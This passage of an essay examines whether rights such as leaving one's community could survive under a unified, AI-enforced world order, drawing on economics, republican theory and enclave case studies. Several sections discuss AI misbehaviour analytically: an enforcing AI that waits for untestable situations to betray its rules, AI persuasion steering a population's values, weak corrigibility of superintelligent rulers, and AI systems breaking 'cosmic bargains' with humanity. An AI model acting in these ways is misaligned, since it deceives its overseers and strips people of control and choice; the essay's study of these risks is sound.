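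In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan summarises his answer to the question of how long a totalitarian regime could last. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan argues that new leaders eased repression partly because they knew that people in freer countries lived better. A regime could keep such news from its future leaders only by cutting itself off and falling dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could avoid this dilemma. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession the main technological one.

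The evidence comes from only a handful of regimes. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, even though a much richer South Korea is just across the border. Still, a unified order run by AI would remove both ways Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes have ended, because no foreign army could defeat it and its AI systems would not age.

Somin adds, in an essay for the Cato Institute, that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving elsewhere. Variety inside the order would help a little, since people in Aldermoor and on the coast could compare how Aldermoor was doing without AI judges and how the coast was doing with them. But nobody could see how either place would fare without the order.

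### How an AI could keep the promise

The best argument that the right could still be real comes from the same technology that makes the order so hard to escape. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in their essay for Forethought, explain how AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years. MacAskill sketches a version for constitutions in his own Forethought essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Applied to an exit clause, the method would work roughly like this:

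1. The founders train an AI to understand the clause and to make enforcing it a goal. They discuss hundreds of awkward cases with it, because a written text can't answer questions its authors never considered.
2. They store copies of the AI in many places, so that no fire or earthquake can destroy them all, and use error-correcting codes to keep the files from changing.
3. They build every military and police machine to obey the constitution, and to stop anyone from making machines that don't.
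4. When a dispute arises, the order starts up a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to drift since the founding. Several copies hear the facts in different orders, compare their conclusions and vote.
5. Before a newer AI takes over any of this work, copies of the original test it in simulated emergencies and examine its internal workings. They go on checking it as it learns.

MacAskill compares the last two steps to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

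The method matters to the nurse because it works against rulers too. East Germany could close its border because thousands of guards obeyed orders. If the governor of a unified order told its machines to stop her train, they would refuse, and the governor would have no other force to send. She would then have what Hohfeld called an immunity, which a legal text alone could not give her.

The clause would have to do more than permit people to leave. It could guarantee every leaver a life worth at least 80 by the standards of the founding, and a move that sets her back by no more than 5. A later governor of Aldermoor could then take no more than 25, even if he wanted more.

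Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their values as they learn about the world, though they think it more likely than not that a determined institution could practically eliminate such drift. They also warn that repeatedly resetting a human mind would be terrible, and that the same might be true of some AIs. The AI that protects everyone else's right to leave might then be a captive itself, unless its designers could make a mind that resetting didn't harm.

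### Why rulers keep their promises

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied how a ruler with a monopoly of force can make promises that people believe. The ruler can build a reputation for keeping promises or accept constraints that make promises difficult to break. Their case is the English Crown, which for much of the seventeenth century borrowed money and failed to repay it on time. In 1604–5 the Crown raised a forced loan of £111,891, nominally for one year, and it still owed £20,363 of this in December 1609.

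Reputation works only while a ruler cares about the future. Suppose a king can gain 50 by refusing to repay a loan, but will lose 10 a year from then on because people stop lending to him. If he values next year's income at 90% of this year's, the lost loans are worth

10 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90,

and he repays. If a war threatens his throne, he may value next year's income at only half of this year's. The lost loans are then worth 10, and he keeps the money. North and Weingast note that early modern rulers often broke their promises in wartime. Others did so when a better source of funds appeared. Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants could lend on a larger scale.

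After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements. Parliament represented people with wealth to protect, and judges no longer depended on the king. Within nine years government borrowing had grown more than tenfold, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders believed the government's promises. Some economic historians doubt that 1688 made that much difference, since interest rates did not fall at once. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on exactly when lenders gained confidence.

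A unified order would have almost no use for a reputation, because it wouldn't need loans, allies or immigrants from abroad. The yearly loss from breaking a promise might be zero, and then any gain would be enough reason to break it. Some constraint would therefore have to make the order keep its promises. North and Weingast think a constitution must be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have an incentive to keep the bargain after they have made it. In England the constraint came from a second body with its own money and supporters. Article 72 of the Soviet constitution promised the republics a free exit, but no comparable body backed that promise.

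An AI-enforced clause would replace the second body with an AI designed to uphold the bargain. Nobody has tested this on a government. The AI could be more dependable than Parliament, whose members could change their minds, but nobody could step in if it failed.

### If the AI or the text is wrong

Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a highly capable AI has the goals its designers intended. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a stable institution would need to solve only a fairly easy version of this problem, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could ban competing systems and take as long as it liked over testing. If designers failed even at that, the result would be a much more serious problem than a badly worded exit clause.

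However, a known gap in testing is that an AI that meant to betray the clause could wait for a situation testers can't fake. They could convincingly simulate one nurse at a railway station, but perhaps not ten million people leaving a region over a decade. The essay's remedies are to supervise the AI closely whenever something unprecedented happens and to read its intentions directly from its internal workings. Both depend on other AIs being trustworthy.

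Storing many copies helps against accidents. If three copies each have a 1% chance of misjudging a case, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong in about

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

of cases, or 0.03%. But if the founders made a mistake in the text, every copy has it, and error correction will preserve it perfectly. They might have given the right to "every human resident" before anyone had made a digital mind, or have forgotten that a community could edit its members' wish to leave.

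A procedure for amending the clause could fix such mistakes, but people could also use it to repeal the clause. The founders might allow only amendments that extend the right. That would work in many cases, though extending one person's right can shrink another's. If a twelve-year-old gains the right to leave Aldermoor on her own, her parents lose the right to keep her there.

### Who tells the judge what happened?

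A freshly started copy of the original AI, acting as judge, has uncorrupted values but knows nothing about the present, so someone has to brief it. If the governor wants to keep people in Aldermoor and tells the judge that there is an epidemic in the valley, even the most faithful judge might approve a quarantine, as the founders would have.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would give different copies of the AI different summaries and let some of them advise on what the others should hear. This guards against accidental bias, but it may not help if every summary draws on records that one agency keeps. The order could let one copy hear directly from the person who wants to leave and send its own inspector to the valley. Cheap AI would make this affordable even for a single nurse.

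The essay also suggests that an institution with complex goals would probably have one central source interpret them, because separate interpreters might diverge and conflict. It acknowledges that this creates a single point of failure and proposes several sources that settle their differences before anyone acts. For an exit clause, a little inconsistency may be useful, because if two interpreters disagree about whether the nurse may leave, she at least learns that her case is arguable.

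The clause would also have to fit with the rest of the constitution. According to the essay, a dominant institution would need to stop people from acquiring weapons that could threaten it, and possibly from escaping its reach and building a rival civilisation. The interpreters would therefore have to decide which departures are dangerous. If they are allowed to refuse any departure that could become a threat, the exception might leave the clause with little effect, because almost any independent community could eventually become one.

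### Slow entrenchment

Rulers could abolish the right to leave gradually. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can secure its power for ten years may use them to develop the means to secure it for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty, and could become permanent this way without ever having a plan for it.

Suppose such a government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period. After ten periods it will have lasted 10,230 years with a probability of

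0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If it also learns from experience, so that the risk halves each period (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. The early periods carry nearly all the risk. An exit clause that takes effect only after a "temporary" emergency may therefore come too late.

The right itself can erode in the same way, through yearly changes that would each seem too small to fight over. If the guaranteed limit starts at 25, the agency might make leaving harder by 2 each year, with a new form or a longer wait, and let life for newcomers get worse by 1. The limit would then rise by 3 a year and reach 100 after 25 years.

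The stored originals have an advantage over human courts. A human judge tends to compare this year's rules with last year's and sees a change of 3, while a judge started up fresh from the founding compares them with the original guarantee and sees that the limit has quadrupled. The same ratchet can also favour liberty. MacAskill observes that the American founders' liberal values have survived for some 250 years in modified form, and might last far longer if AI-enforced institutions adopted them. Founders could begin with a clause they trust to hold for ten years and use that time to strengthen it.

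### Leaving by permission

Suppose all this works, and the nurse can go wherever she likes. A republican would ask on whose terms she goes. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. In Pettit's terms, the worker has latitude but no liberty, because she can speak only as long as the employer is willing. Pettit counts moving home among the basic liberties that people need to hold securely. If the nurse can leave only as long as those in power are willing to let her, she too has latitude but no liberty.

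The objection applies less clearly if the agency *cannot* change the clause. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that on Pettit's theory, something external must remove a powerful person's option of interfering to stop them from dominating others. Moral conviction isn't enough, since convictions can change. But Simpson notes that Pettit's earlier work makes an exception for an inner check that disables someone, as a phobia does. For example, a man too terrified of water to get into a boat has no power to follow you across a lake, whatever he may want to do to you there.

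An AI's commitment to an exit clause could resemble a conviction or a phobia. The guardian that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe seems closer to conviction, since it is competent and doesn't want to break the rules. Designers could try to make the commitment more like a phobia, perhaps by building machines that shut down when anyone orders them to hold a person who has asked to leave. If neither the rulers nor the AI could alter those machines or build others, no one would have the power to stop her. On Pettit's account, the rulers and the AI would then not dominate her in this respect.

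That condition is hard to meet, because an agency that can design its own successors can usually change what they are able to do. It also covers only the choice to leave. The agency might still be able to ruin the nurse's career at will, and if it could do so in every community, leaving Aldermoor wouldn't protect her.

Simpson thinks nobody can meet Pettit's standard. He imagines three masters and a slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can. Even if all three are benevolent, the slave depends on their staying that way. Citizens are in the same position, since a people strong enough to control its government is also strong enough to gang up on any one of its members. Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on civic virtue, which no institution can replace.

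In the 2026 paper, Pettit asks for adequate rather than absolute security. People should be able to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and social norms may sometimes protect them enough for that. This standard makes freedom among neighbours possible, but it also weakens the case against the order, because if neighbours' norms can make someone secure enough, a thoroughly tested AI's values might too. The best answer is probably that neighbours who break a norm face the disapproval of other people they need, while a supreme agency has no peers to disapprove of it.

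The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, objects less to domination than to subordination, which means being placed below another person in a hierarchy. He thinks only natural persons can stand in that relation. On this view, an impersonal AI could not subordinate the nurse, but the officials with special access to it could.

### Can people judge a ruler much cleverer than they are?

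Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a more modest arrangement than a unified order. A single superintelligent AI has a limited constitutional role, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override or dismiss the AI, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI honestly tries to do its job. The arrangement then has to meet six conditions:

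- **Legitimacy:** people can assess and accept the reasons for the AI's decisions.
- **Accountability:** it has to explain itself, and somebody can impose penalties.
- **Corrigibility:** people can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** people can effectively contest what it does.
- **Subsidiarity:** it acts only where lower levels of government can't cope.
- **Resilience:** society keeps working if it fails.

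Rost finds structural failures on four criteria. Better design might fix subsidiarity, by giving independent reviewers power over the limits of the AI's role, and resilience, by using several AIs that check one another. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder, and Rost expects them to need new theory, because existing theories assume that the governed can roughly follow their governors' thinking. Accountability and corrigibility depend on technical progress.

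The failures also tend to occur together. A central bank may be obscure about its reasoning and still answer to legislators, who can replace its governor, because they can judge for themselves whether inflation is under control. If overseers can't judge a superintelligence's work, explaining, contesting and penalising all fail.

Critics might say that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail standards designed for human ones. Rost reasonably replies that the same conditions give mixed results when applied to existing institutions, but concedes that some failures may reveal limits in the theories.

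An exit clause is easier to oversee than most of what a government does, because people can see for themselves whether the nurse's train left. Rost suggests confining an AI's authority to areas where people can judge it by results, and exit looks like one. Exceptions would be harder to oversee. If the AI refuses to let Aldermoor take its data centre, citing a danger that no human can understand, people can't tell whether the refusal is honest.

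An AI that enforces the exit clause against the rulers has to disobey them, but a corrigible AI, one that people can correct, has to obey someone. If the governor can correct it, the clause lasts only as long as the governor likes it, and if nobody can, a faulty clause lasts forever. The obvious solution is to divide the authority to correct the AI among many parties.

### Dividing the power

Kant thought that even a race of devils could live under good laws, provided they were intelligent and their selfish aims checked one another. An order could apply the idea by having three enforcers instead of one. Suppose each has a 5% chance of someday wanting to trap people, independently of the others. If closing a border takes two of them, the risk is

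3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7%. If it takes all three, the risk falls to about 0.01%. But any one of them could then let out a group that was breeding a plague, and if each has a 5% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 14%. Requiring two seems the better compromise. (If all three enforcers came from the same training process, a single flaw might turn them together, and the risk of a closed border would be back near 5%.)

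Such an order is still unified if its enforcers share a constitution and, when they disagree, the loser accepts the vote. But the vote protects the nurse only if two enforcers can restrain a third that ignores it. The more each enforcer could resist the others, the closer the world comes to a balance of power between states, with some risk of war. And if any two can always restrain the third, any two can also join forces against the nurse, like Simpson's masters.

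Communities could hold cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers that a machine checks before it accepts an instruction. The order might need keys from 900 of 1,000 communities to amend the exit clause. Aldermoor could not block an amendment alone, so it would be better protected by a rule that a community's exit terms can't change without that community's key. Neither rule would help the nurse if Aldermoor's council used its key to trap her, so there is reason to give residents keys too. The order would remain unified, since it would keep all the force. It could also build new machines that don't check for keys, unless the old ones stopped it. If the communities' keys could shut the enforcer down, it would no longer be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it couldn't prevent threats to its own supremacy.

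Reserved computing power and energy would improve what a community could expect outside the order. If Aldermoor had a data centre and a dam that the agency couldn't switch off, its outside option might rise from 20 to 70. With c still at 60, the limit would fall from 140 to

100 − 70 + 60 = 90.

That is still high, but it is now less than the full value of staying. By contrast, the draft treaty's Article XV requires departing countries to give up their large chip clusters.

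A reserve that the agency can seize protects Aldermoor no better than a promise. Aldermoor could hold the reserve by force only under defence-dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. MacAskill points out that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them, though he thinks advanced technology might make such an advantage last. If Aldermoor could hold out, the order would still count as unified because it would be safe from being overpowered, but it would no longer have decisive power over the valley.

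Outside inspectors could check that the machines still obey the clause. Before a merger, each founder can inspect the others' systems. Afterwards nobody is truly outside, though each community could keep a copy of the original AI and compare it with the one in use. This would leave the order unified and make secret changes harder. But discovering a violation doesn't stop it. After 1688, people who distrusted the English government could at least decline to lend to it, while Aldermoor's inspectors might only be able to publish a report. The inspectors would have some leverage if the machines needed their approval every month to keep running, but they would then hold much of the power, and someone would have to inspect them.

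### What would make the right real

These arguments suggest six conditions for a reliable right to leave one's community. A single agency can fully meet some of them but cannot meet one of them at all.

| Condition | Can a single agency meet it? |
|---|---|
| A decent minimum for leavers and a low maximum cost of leaving | Yes, if it is rich |
| At least one place free of the order's own burdens, open to newcomers | Yes, if the place is not dangerous |
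| Narrow exceptions that ordinary people can check | Mostly, but not where the danger is beyond human understanding |
| Machines that nobody can turn against people who leave | Perhaps, if alignment succeeds |
| Judges who gain nothing by keeping people in | Only approximately, with original copies that leavers can brief |
| A remedy that works without the agency's cooperation | No |

The last condition requires some power that the agency doesn't control, such as a second enforcer or a community that can defend itself. If a right needs such a remedy, a right to leave can't be fully real under one agency.

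That may be too strict. People also rely on protections that make a wrong impossible, and a machine that can't hold the nurse captive would serve her better than a court that might free her later. If the fourth condition held with near certainty, she could do without the sixth. Nobody can offer that certainty today, and a mistake might be permanent, so a cautious founder would also want to divide power somewhat, even if that made the order less unified.

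The founders would have to settle this before the merger was complete. Until then, each has its own forces and can refuse to hand them over before it has tested the machines and read the clause. Afterwards, only the agency could fix a defective clause, and it might prefer to leave it as it is.

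## What would an enclave need in order to last?

Aldermoor's people might decide that independence isn't worth the trouble and ask the order to leave them alone, with their own courts and schools. The valley would then be an enclave, and the order could end the arrangement whenever it liked. Many communities already live by their own rules within reach of a much stronger power, and some have done so for a long time.

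### The Amish and Social Security

From 1955, self-employed American farmers had to pay into Social Security, the public pension scheme. Many Amish refused because they regard insurance as a failure to trust God and think the church should look after its own old people. In 1961 tax agents seized three workhorses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, and sold them to cover his debt. Newspapers across the country took his side.

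Congress gave the Amish a narrow exemption from Social Security tax in 1965. Self-employed people can apply if they belong to a religious group that opposes insurance, but they must give up all benefits. The group must look after its dependent members and must have existed since the end of 1950, so nobody can found a church to avoid the tax. The Amish still pay income and property taxes.

In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to widen the Social Security tax exemption for an Amish employer who argued that religious freedom excused him from paying the tax for his Amish workers. Congress extended the exemption to Amish employees of Amish employers in 1988.

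An ordinary majority in Congress could repeal the Amish exemption from Social Security at any time. It has lasted more than sixty years, probably because it costs other people so little. The Amish neither pay into the system nor draw benefits from it, and few outsiders would want to live as they do to qualify.

### North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel is a small island in India's Andaman Islands. Perhaps 50 to 200 people live there by hunting, fishing and gathering, and they usually shoot arrows at visitors. Ramsahoye cites them as a people whose geography protected their culture. Even in the nineteenth century, it protected them only partly. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, landed and took six islanders to Port Blair, where they fell ill. The two adults died, and he sent the four children home with presents.

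Today the main protection for the people of North Sentinel Island is Indian law. A 1956 regulation lets the authorities close tribal areas to outsiders, and boats must stay five nautical miles away. Indian anthropologists used to visit and leave gifts, and in 1991 the islanders took coconuts directly from them, but the government ended these visits in the mid-1990s. The islanders killed two fishermen who drifted ashore in 2006 and an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018. India has not tried to arrest any islanders for these killings.

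The Indian government could change the regulation without asking anybody on the island. The islanders have never made an agreement with India and may not know the country exists. The patrols also don't catch everyone. In March 2025 another American landed, left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut on the beach, and departed unharmed before the police arrested him. He could easily have brought influenza to the island. The neighbouring Great Andamanese have fallen from several thousand when the British settled there in 1858 to about fifty now, largely because of imported disease.

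### Hong Kong

Hong Kong had a much more impressive guarantee. In the Joint Declaration of 19 December 1984, Britain agreed to hand the city over to China on 1 July 1997. China promised the city a high degree of autonomy in everything except defence and foreign affairs, courts with the final say over its cases, and an unchanged social and economic system for fifty years. The two governments registered the treaty with the United Nations, but they named no court or arbitrator to hear disputes about it. A committee of China's national legislature also has the final power to interpret the Basic Law, which serves as the city's constitution.

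For some time the promise meant a good deal. When half a million people marched against a security bill in 2003, the city's government dropped it. But by 2017 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry was calling the Joint Declaration a historical document with no practical significance. After the mass protests of 2019, the committee in Beijing imposed its own national security law on 30 June 2020, with sentences of up to life imprisonment for secession and subversion. The next year Beijing cut the directly elected seats in the city's legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and began to vet every candidate.

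China's government maintains that it restored order and has kept its promises. Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of the treaty, but could do little for the city. It offered visas instead, and more than 150,000 people have used them to move to Britain.

### Próspera

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, with its own taxes, regulations and system for settling disputes. Honduras's Supreme Court struck down an earlier scheme for such zones in October 2012, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile account. Two months later Congress removed the four constitutional judges who had opposed it, and in January 2013 it passed the very similar scheme that made Próspera possible. When a majority removes judges to grant an enclave its privileges, the next majority has strong reason to revoke those privileges.

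The investors seem to have expected this, because they obtained legal commitments. Deloitte's *Legal Alert* explains that the zone law allowed agreements guaranteeing at least ten years of transition after any repeal. Próspera signed such an agreement in March 2021 and claims fifty years. Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* reports that it bases this claim on a trade agreement with the United States and an unrelated treaty between Honduras and Kuwait.

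The repeal came in April 2022, under a new left-wing government. That December, Próspera's owners filed a claim for up to $10.775 billion at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) records the claim and the Supreme Court's ruling of 20 September 2024, which declared the whole legal framework for the zones unconstitutional. Próspera ZEDE responded in *Honduran Supreme Court’s ZEDE Ruling Threatens Livelihoods of Thousands of Honduran Families* (2024) that the ruling did not apply to it. But the *Legal Stability Disclosure and Disclaimer* on Próspera's website warns of possible expropriation, property damage and violence. It adds, though, that the second vote needed to repeal the constitutional articles may no longer be possible.

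Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but a new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID convention again in March 2026, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). By late 2026 the investors had cut their claim to about $1.6 billion. Mealey's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) reports that the tribunal refused to deal with Honduras's objections to its jurisdiction first, so it will hear them with the rest of the case.

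Próspera is still in business. In July it announced a partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). Pineda's angry radio editorial *Próspera* (2026) says that the economic development secretary signed an agreement the same month recognising the zone as a go-between with foreign investors. But El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that in September the state's attorneys filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, who responded through the zone with an offer of talks. Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026) still calls the zones legally void.

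A tribunal like this one awards money, and it is unlikely to make Honduras let a company govern part of Roatán. So Próspera is protected by the price of removing it, which at $1.6 billion is about 4% of Honduras's annual GDP. That price is credible only because Honduras wants foreign investors and doesn't control the tribunal. A unified order would have no outside investors to attract, and an enclave inside it would have no independent tribunal to hear its claim.

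### Why the weaker promises did better

The two communities with the weakest legal protection have been left in peace, while the two with a treaty or a fifty-year guarantee have not. Four famous cases can't prove much, and an obvious explanation that has little to do with law is that people insist on elaborate guarantees when they expect a fight. The Indian government wants nothing from North Sentinel. But Hong Kong's protesters were demanding a say in who ruled the city, which Beijing saw as a threat to its authority, and Próspera's existence puts in dispute who makes the law in Honduras.

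Whether an enclave lasts also depends on its neighbours. Pineda complains that Próspera plans to develop land claimed by the Garifuna, an Afro-Indigenous people on the Caribbean coast, without consulting them. The Amish have bought a lot of farmland, but from willing sellers, and they live under the same county governments as their neighbours.

Aldermoor would probably look more like the Amish if it wanted only human judges and teachers and didn't campaign against AI judges elsewhere. That condition is uncomfortable because it means the valley would be safest if it never spoke out.

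### Running out of supplies

An enclave can also fail when nobody wishes it harm. If type 1 diabetes is as common in Aldermoor as in the United States, about one resident in 200 has it, or 250 people, and they need insulin to live. Even if the order never thought of withholding insulin, everyone outside might take a cure that the valley's church forbade. The last insulin factory could then close for lack of customers without anyone outside noticing, and those 250 people would die.

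A government can use a territory's dependence to coerce it, as Moscow did when it cut off Lithuania's oil in 1990. Hong Kong depends on the mainland for most of its fresh water. The North Sentinelese need nothing from India, but they also have no antibiotics, and few communities would accept such isolation if they knew what they lacked.

The sensible course is in between. Aldermoor could store a year or two of medicine, which would give it time, and keep a small plant that could make the most important drugs. Capable AI should make such plants much cheaper to run, and people who object to AI judges might not mind using AI to make medicine. The valley would still need spare parts, so the order would have to keep selling them or give the valley the designs and machines to make its own.

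An enclave has a better chance of lasting if the larger order also depends on it. In 1997 Hong Kong's economy was about 18% the size of mainland China's, and China relied on its port, its banks and its access to foreign capital. By 2023 the figure was about 2%. Beijing had political reasons for imposing the national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, and it might have done the same to a richer city, but by then it had much less to lose.

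### Being outgrown

Most of that change came from growth on the mainland, and AI could produce much larger gaps. Suppose that Aldermoor's economy grows at 2% a year while the rest of the world grows at 30%, a rate that some researchers use as the threshold for explosive growth. After twenty years, the ratio of outside wealth to the valley's wealth has risen by a factor of

(1.30 ÷ 1.02)²⁰ ≈ 128.

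The valley is about one and a half times as rich as it was, and the outside world is 190 times as rich. Nobody has taken anything from Aldermoor. If its people cared only about their own standard of living, they might be happy.

The trouble comes from things that growth can't multiply, such as land. Suppose that a family's land in the valley is worth five years of its income, and that the order taxes land everywhere at 1% of its market value. The family pays 5% of its income. If land prices keep up with outside wealth, then twenty years later the same tax comes to

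0.05 × 128 = 6.4

times the family's income. It has to sell. The tax law hasn't changed, and it treats everyone alike.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a very old precedent, the replacement of hunting and gathering by farming. Farmers got more food from each acre, so they could support more people and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they replaced, and most people would probably not have chosen the change if they had been able to choose. Assadi calls a future shaped this way an "evolutionary future" and thinks a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders might each prevent one.

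A unified order could protect Aldermoor by taxing its land at its founding value and forbidding outsiders to buy any. The valley can't secure these protections for itself, because even a tenfold military advantage for defenders would be gone in under ten years at these rates of growth. So an enclave may need the order's active help to survive.

Being outgrown does make Aldermoor easier to spare. If its people start out as rich as the average, the valley's share of the world's wealth falls from about six millionths to about a twentieth of one millionth over twenty years. An order that was willing to spare the valley at the start would therefore give up a far smaller share of the world's wealth by sparing it later. But the valley would also have lost nearly all its bargaining power by then, so its survival would depend largely on whether the order was willing to spare it in the first place.

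### Losing the next generation

Enclaves also need people to carry on. If each couple has n children and a share s of them stay, then each generation is n × s ÷ 2 times as large as the one before. Amish couples have around six children, and about 85% of these join the church, which gives

6 × 0.85 ÷ 2 = 2.55.

This is why the Amish now number about 400,000 and double roughly every twenty years, although anyone may leave. They could lose almost two-thirds of their children and still not shrink. If Aldermoor's couples have two children each, all of them have to stay to keep the population steady. Otherwise the valley needs to recruit outsiders, who will have their own views about judges.

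Growth outside makes this worse, because each year the coast has more to offer an eighteen-year-old. Some will want the money. Others will want a treatment the valley can't afford for a sick parent, and it would be hard to call them disloyal for leaving.

A culture can disappear even if nobody leaves. Aldermoor's residents might spend their evenings with entertainment that the coast's AI systems make for each viewer, and after thirty years they might vote for AI judges by a large majority. Ramsahoye describes a version in which AI steers a population's values so gradually that people experience each step as their own choice. It could also happen without a plan, because the ideas that spread best are the ones that survive.

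### Walls that keep people in

Ramsahoye sorts these dangers with two variables. Cultural integrity is a community's ability to keep its way of life going, by passing it on to children and absorbing newcomers. Permeability is how easily people and information cross its borders. If either is high or low throughout the world, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Borders hard to cross | Borders easy to cross |
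|---|---|---|
| **High cultural integrity** | "Meta-dystopian enclosure": many distinct communities, all sealed, which nobody can leave | "Meta-utopian uplift": many distinct communities, with people and ideas moving between them |
| **Low cultural integrity** | "Cultural collapse": sealed communities that have lost their own cultures and can't start new ones | "Monocultural takeover": one culture spreads everywhere and replaces the rest |

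Only the top right is meant to be desirable, and it is roughly Nozick's world of many communities. The real world is somewhere in the middle, with cultures competing and no clear winner. Ramsahoye allows that enclosure would be moderately good if every community were decent and everyone happened to live in the right one. Even then, people who changed their minds would be stuck, and communities could not learn from each other's mistakes. Cultural collapse could be reversible if a few places were still experimenting or some contact with outsiders returned, much as contact with the Islamic and Byzantine worlds helped medieval Europe.

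Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the essay, describes what he calls the symmetry problem. The natural defence against takeover is a shield, such as a closed border or a filter on incoming information. But a shield that keeps out foreign influence also keeps members in, silences dissent, and stops people from learning that others live differently. If a community lowers the shield to free its members, the influence returns. Even if nobody orders communities to put up shields, those without them might disappear, eventually leaving only sealed ones.

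Aggarwal concludes that a good outcome depends on making shields selective, and that nobody knows yet whether this can be done.

### Could a shield be selective?

For the movement of people, it seems that it can. Permeability covers several things that a community can set separately. The Amish let anyone leave, take in very few outsiders, and keep television out of the house. Aldermoor could likewise let anyone leave by the coast road while making newcomers wait ten years for a vote. That would keep newcomers from quickly voting out its courts, and it wouldn't trap anybody.

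Information is harder, because a resident has to know something about the coast before she can choose it, and any source of those facts can also carry the coast's persuasion. Suppose Aldermoor bans outside broadcasts and personal AI companions from homes and streets. In return, the order runs a reading room in the town where any adult can ask anything in private. The council then can't stop residents from learning about the world, and the coast reaches only those who ask. This resembles UniGov's mix of embassies and a ban on unwanted films.

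This would be a real improvement on a sealed border, but it has weak points. In a small town everyone sees who goes into the reading room. A private device at home would solve that, but it would also open a hole in the shield. It is also hard to decide who should write the answers. The council would leave out the pleasant parts of life on the coast, while the order's AI could talk people into leaving without saying anything false, by choosing which truths to tell. The rules could restrict the AI to dull material such as prices and laws, plus interviews with former residents picked at random, including some who regret going.

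Readers also go home and talk. Suppose that 100 residents a year pick up some powerful new idea in the reading room, and that each person who has it passes it on to R others on average. If R is below 1, the idea eventually reaches about

100 ÷ (1 − R)

people. That is 200 people if R is 0.5, and 1,000 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the idea can spread through the valley however few people visit the room.

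So a selective shield works as long as the most contagious ideas stay below that threshold among people who hear them second-hand. Most foreign ideas probably do, since Amish communities have lived beside American popular culture for a century, but ideas that an AI has designed to spread might not. Aldermoor could lower R by discouraging residents from discussing what they had read, or by punishing those who did, but this is how protecting residents turns into imprisoning them. Teaching people to recognise manipulation would be better, if it works against AI much cleverer than the teachers.

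### A bounded share for humanity

Some writers on advanced AI expect all of humanity to end up in an enclave. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this family of ideas "cosmic bargains". In these bargains, humans accept a limited part of the universe and leave the rest to AI systems, in exchange for survival and the chance to flourish inside their part. A single settlement fixes this structure permanently.

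The idea appeals to people because the AI might have to give up so little. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so an AI that eventually controlled the whole galaxy could leave humans the Sun and give up less than one part in 100 billion of its stars. A related proposal in the survey, "Stratified Utopia", makes the trade look even better. Many human values, such as family life and the care of sacred places, need only modest resources near Earth. Others, such as the utilitarian wish for as much happiness as possible, need enormous resources but can use distant ones. If the inner region were devoted to the first kind of value and everything beyond it to the second, each might be about 99% fulfilled.

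Leaving the Earth and the Sun to humans would be a bigger sacrifice in the early years, before the AI systems have expanded into space. The two would then be nearly all the AI systems have, and giving them up could slow the rest of the expansion. Humans might also build another AI that sought a larger share. Any deal would therefore have to forbid building such an AI, and the humans would have to accept inspection, just as Aldermoor would.

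It also isn't obvious why the AI systems would keep the bargain. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists several possible reasons. Humans control AI development for now and can refuse to release a system. Both sides may gain from a deal, or each may be able to destroy the other during the transition. An AI that hopes to trade with other powers might want a record of keeping promises to the weak. Most of these reasons would eventually stop applying. Humans can't threaten to withhold a system they have already released, and a unified order would have little use for a reputation unless it someday met another civilisation. The survey also mentions arguments from decision theory, which it treats as speculative, that an AI might honour human interests because of how similar agents elsewhere would reason.

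According to the survey, people can't know whether an AI will honour a deal unless they can read its mind. But if they could do that, they could probably just build an AI with the right goals and wouldn't need a deal.

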